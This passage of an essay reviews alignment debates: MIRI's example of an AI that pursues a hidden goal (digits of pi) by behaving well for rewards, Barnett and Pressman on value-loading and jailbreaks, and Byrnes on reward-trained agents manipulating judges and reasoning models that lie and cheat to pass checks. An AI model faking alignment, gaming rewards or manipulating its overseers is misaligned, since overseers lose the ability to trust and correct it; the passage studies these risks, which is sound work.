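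A critic of this reply points out that training can correct preferences too. If half of an AI's training cases reward it for doing the right thing, it loses as much by acting badly as by getting a fact wrong. The corrections become finer as the AI improves. For example, an AI that has learned never to lie can next learn that it is all right to lie to a Nazi who is looking for someone to kill.

The MIRI side answers with an example of an AI whose designers want it to make diamonds. Suppose the AI wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will get to calculate more of them if it makes diamonds for now. It does everything the designers reward, so they can't use rewards to tell it apart from an AI that wants diamonds.

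The critic is right that training shapes behaviour on cases like the ones it covers. The imaginary pi-calculating AI shows that good behaviour on those cases can have more than one cause, but not which cause is more likely. That depends on how the AI came to behave well, and a language model that learned from human writing may be less likely than the pi-calculating AI to have such a strange goal.

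Even if the AI cares about exactly the function its designers chose, Barnett's argument also requires that function to stay accurate when a capable system tries to maximise it, but GPT-4's good answers to ordinary moral questions are evidence only about ordinary cases. The predictor that overrated answer C would also have passed most tests on ordinary questions. Barnett's argument is stronger if the system uses the function to reject plans that look bad than if it searches for the plan with the highest score.

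In 2025, JD Pressman went further than Barnett and claimed that the value-loading problem as Bostrom had stated it was basically solved. He said we now have a reasonable way to get a good representation of human value judgements into a machine and have the machine act on it. He thought people overlooked this because they preferred to talk about jailbreaks, which are texts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training.

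A critic replied that jailbreaks were the evidence that mattered. In the critic's view, solving Bostrom's problem requires an AI to internalise a value, and a model hasn't internalised good values if someone can make it behave badly just by giving it the right text. The critic argued that the problem remains unsolved because every language model can be jailbroken. The critic accepted that current models understand our values to some extent and tend to act on them, but called this a weak preference.

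Pressman then revised his claim. He said "solved" was probably an overstatement he made out of frustration with people who saw no progress, and that he should have written "generalise" instead of "internalise". He meant only that we now have a plausible descriptive model of human values. Developers could use this model to direct another system, without either the model or the system internalising the values, and add other parts that detect when something is going wrong.

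The revised claim is much easier to defend, and it answers part of the critic's argument, since a text model that someone can manipulate needn't be the whole system. But jailbreaks are a problem for descriptive models too. A system rewarded for high scores is in effect searching for texts that score well, and some of those texts may do so by confusing the model. The system can find them without anyone intending a jailbreak, just by trying many answers and keeping the ones with high scores. The extra safeguards would have to catch these cases.

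### Imitation and reinforcement

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns the way brains do, thinks the good behaviour of current language models depends on how they were trained. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that they get nearly all their abilities by imitating people. When a model learns that a person would write a certain word next, it becomes more likely to write that word itself. It also picks up human habits and wishes, because these shaped the writing it learned from.

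He illustrates this with made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰. That might rise to 0.1% after training on text, 1% after learning from human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On those figures, training on text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 or 50 factors of ten by which the probability increases. The later stages mostly change how often the model does things it could already do.

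A system that learned only from rewards would have no such connection to people. Byrnes imagines it watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. It learns what Ahmed wants and that queueing gets people ice cream, but none of this makes it want to queue or care whether Ahmed gets any. It could predict human judgements very well and use its predictions to manipulate the judges. Byrnes says he disagreed with Barnett about this. If an agent is kind in the 95% of situations where kindness benefits it, he thinks it is a mistake to expect it to be kind in the other 5%.

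Byrnes expects human-level AI to be of this second type, but nobody has built it yet, so his strongest conclusions rest on a forecast. He is already worried about language models, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards any method that passes the check. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Better checks would presumably help, but he doesn't know whether they could prevent the problem entirely.

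Developers may be least able to rely on a predictor when they train a system mainly by reward. A language model that mostly imitates decent people needs only a little guidance from the predictor's scores, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in them. The more its behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the more it depends on the scores being right, including for strategies that no person has tried and no judge has seen.
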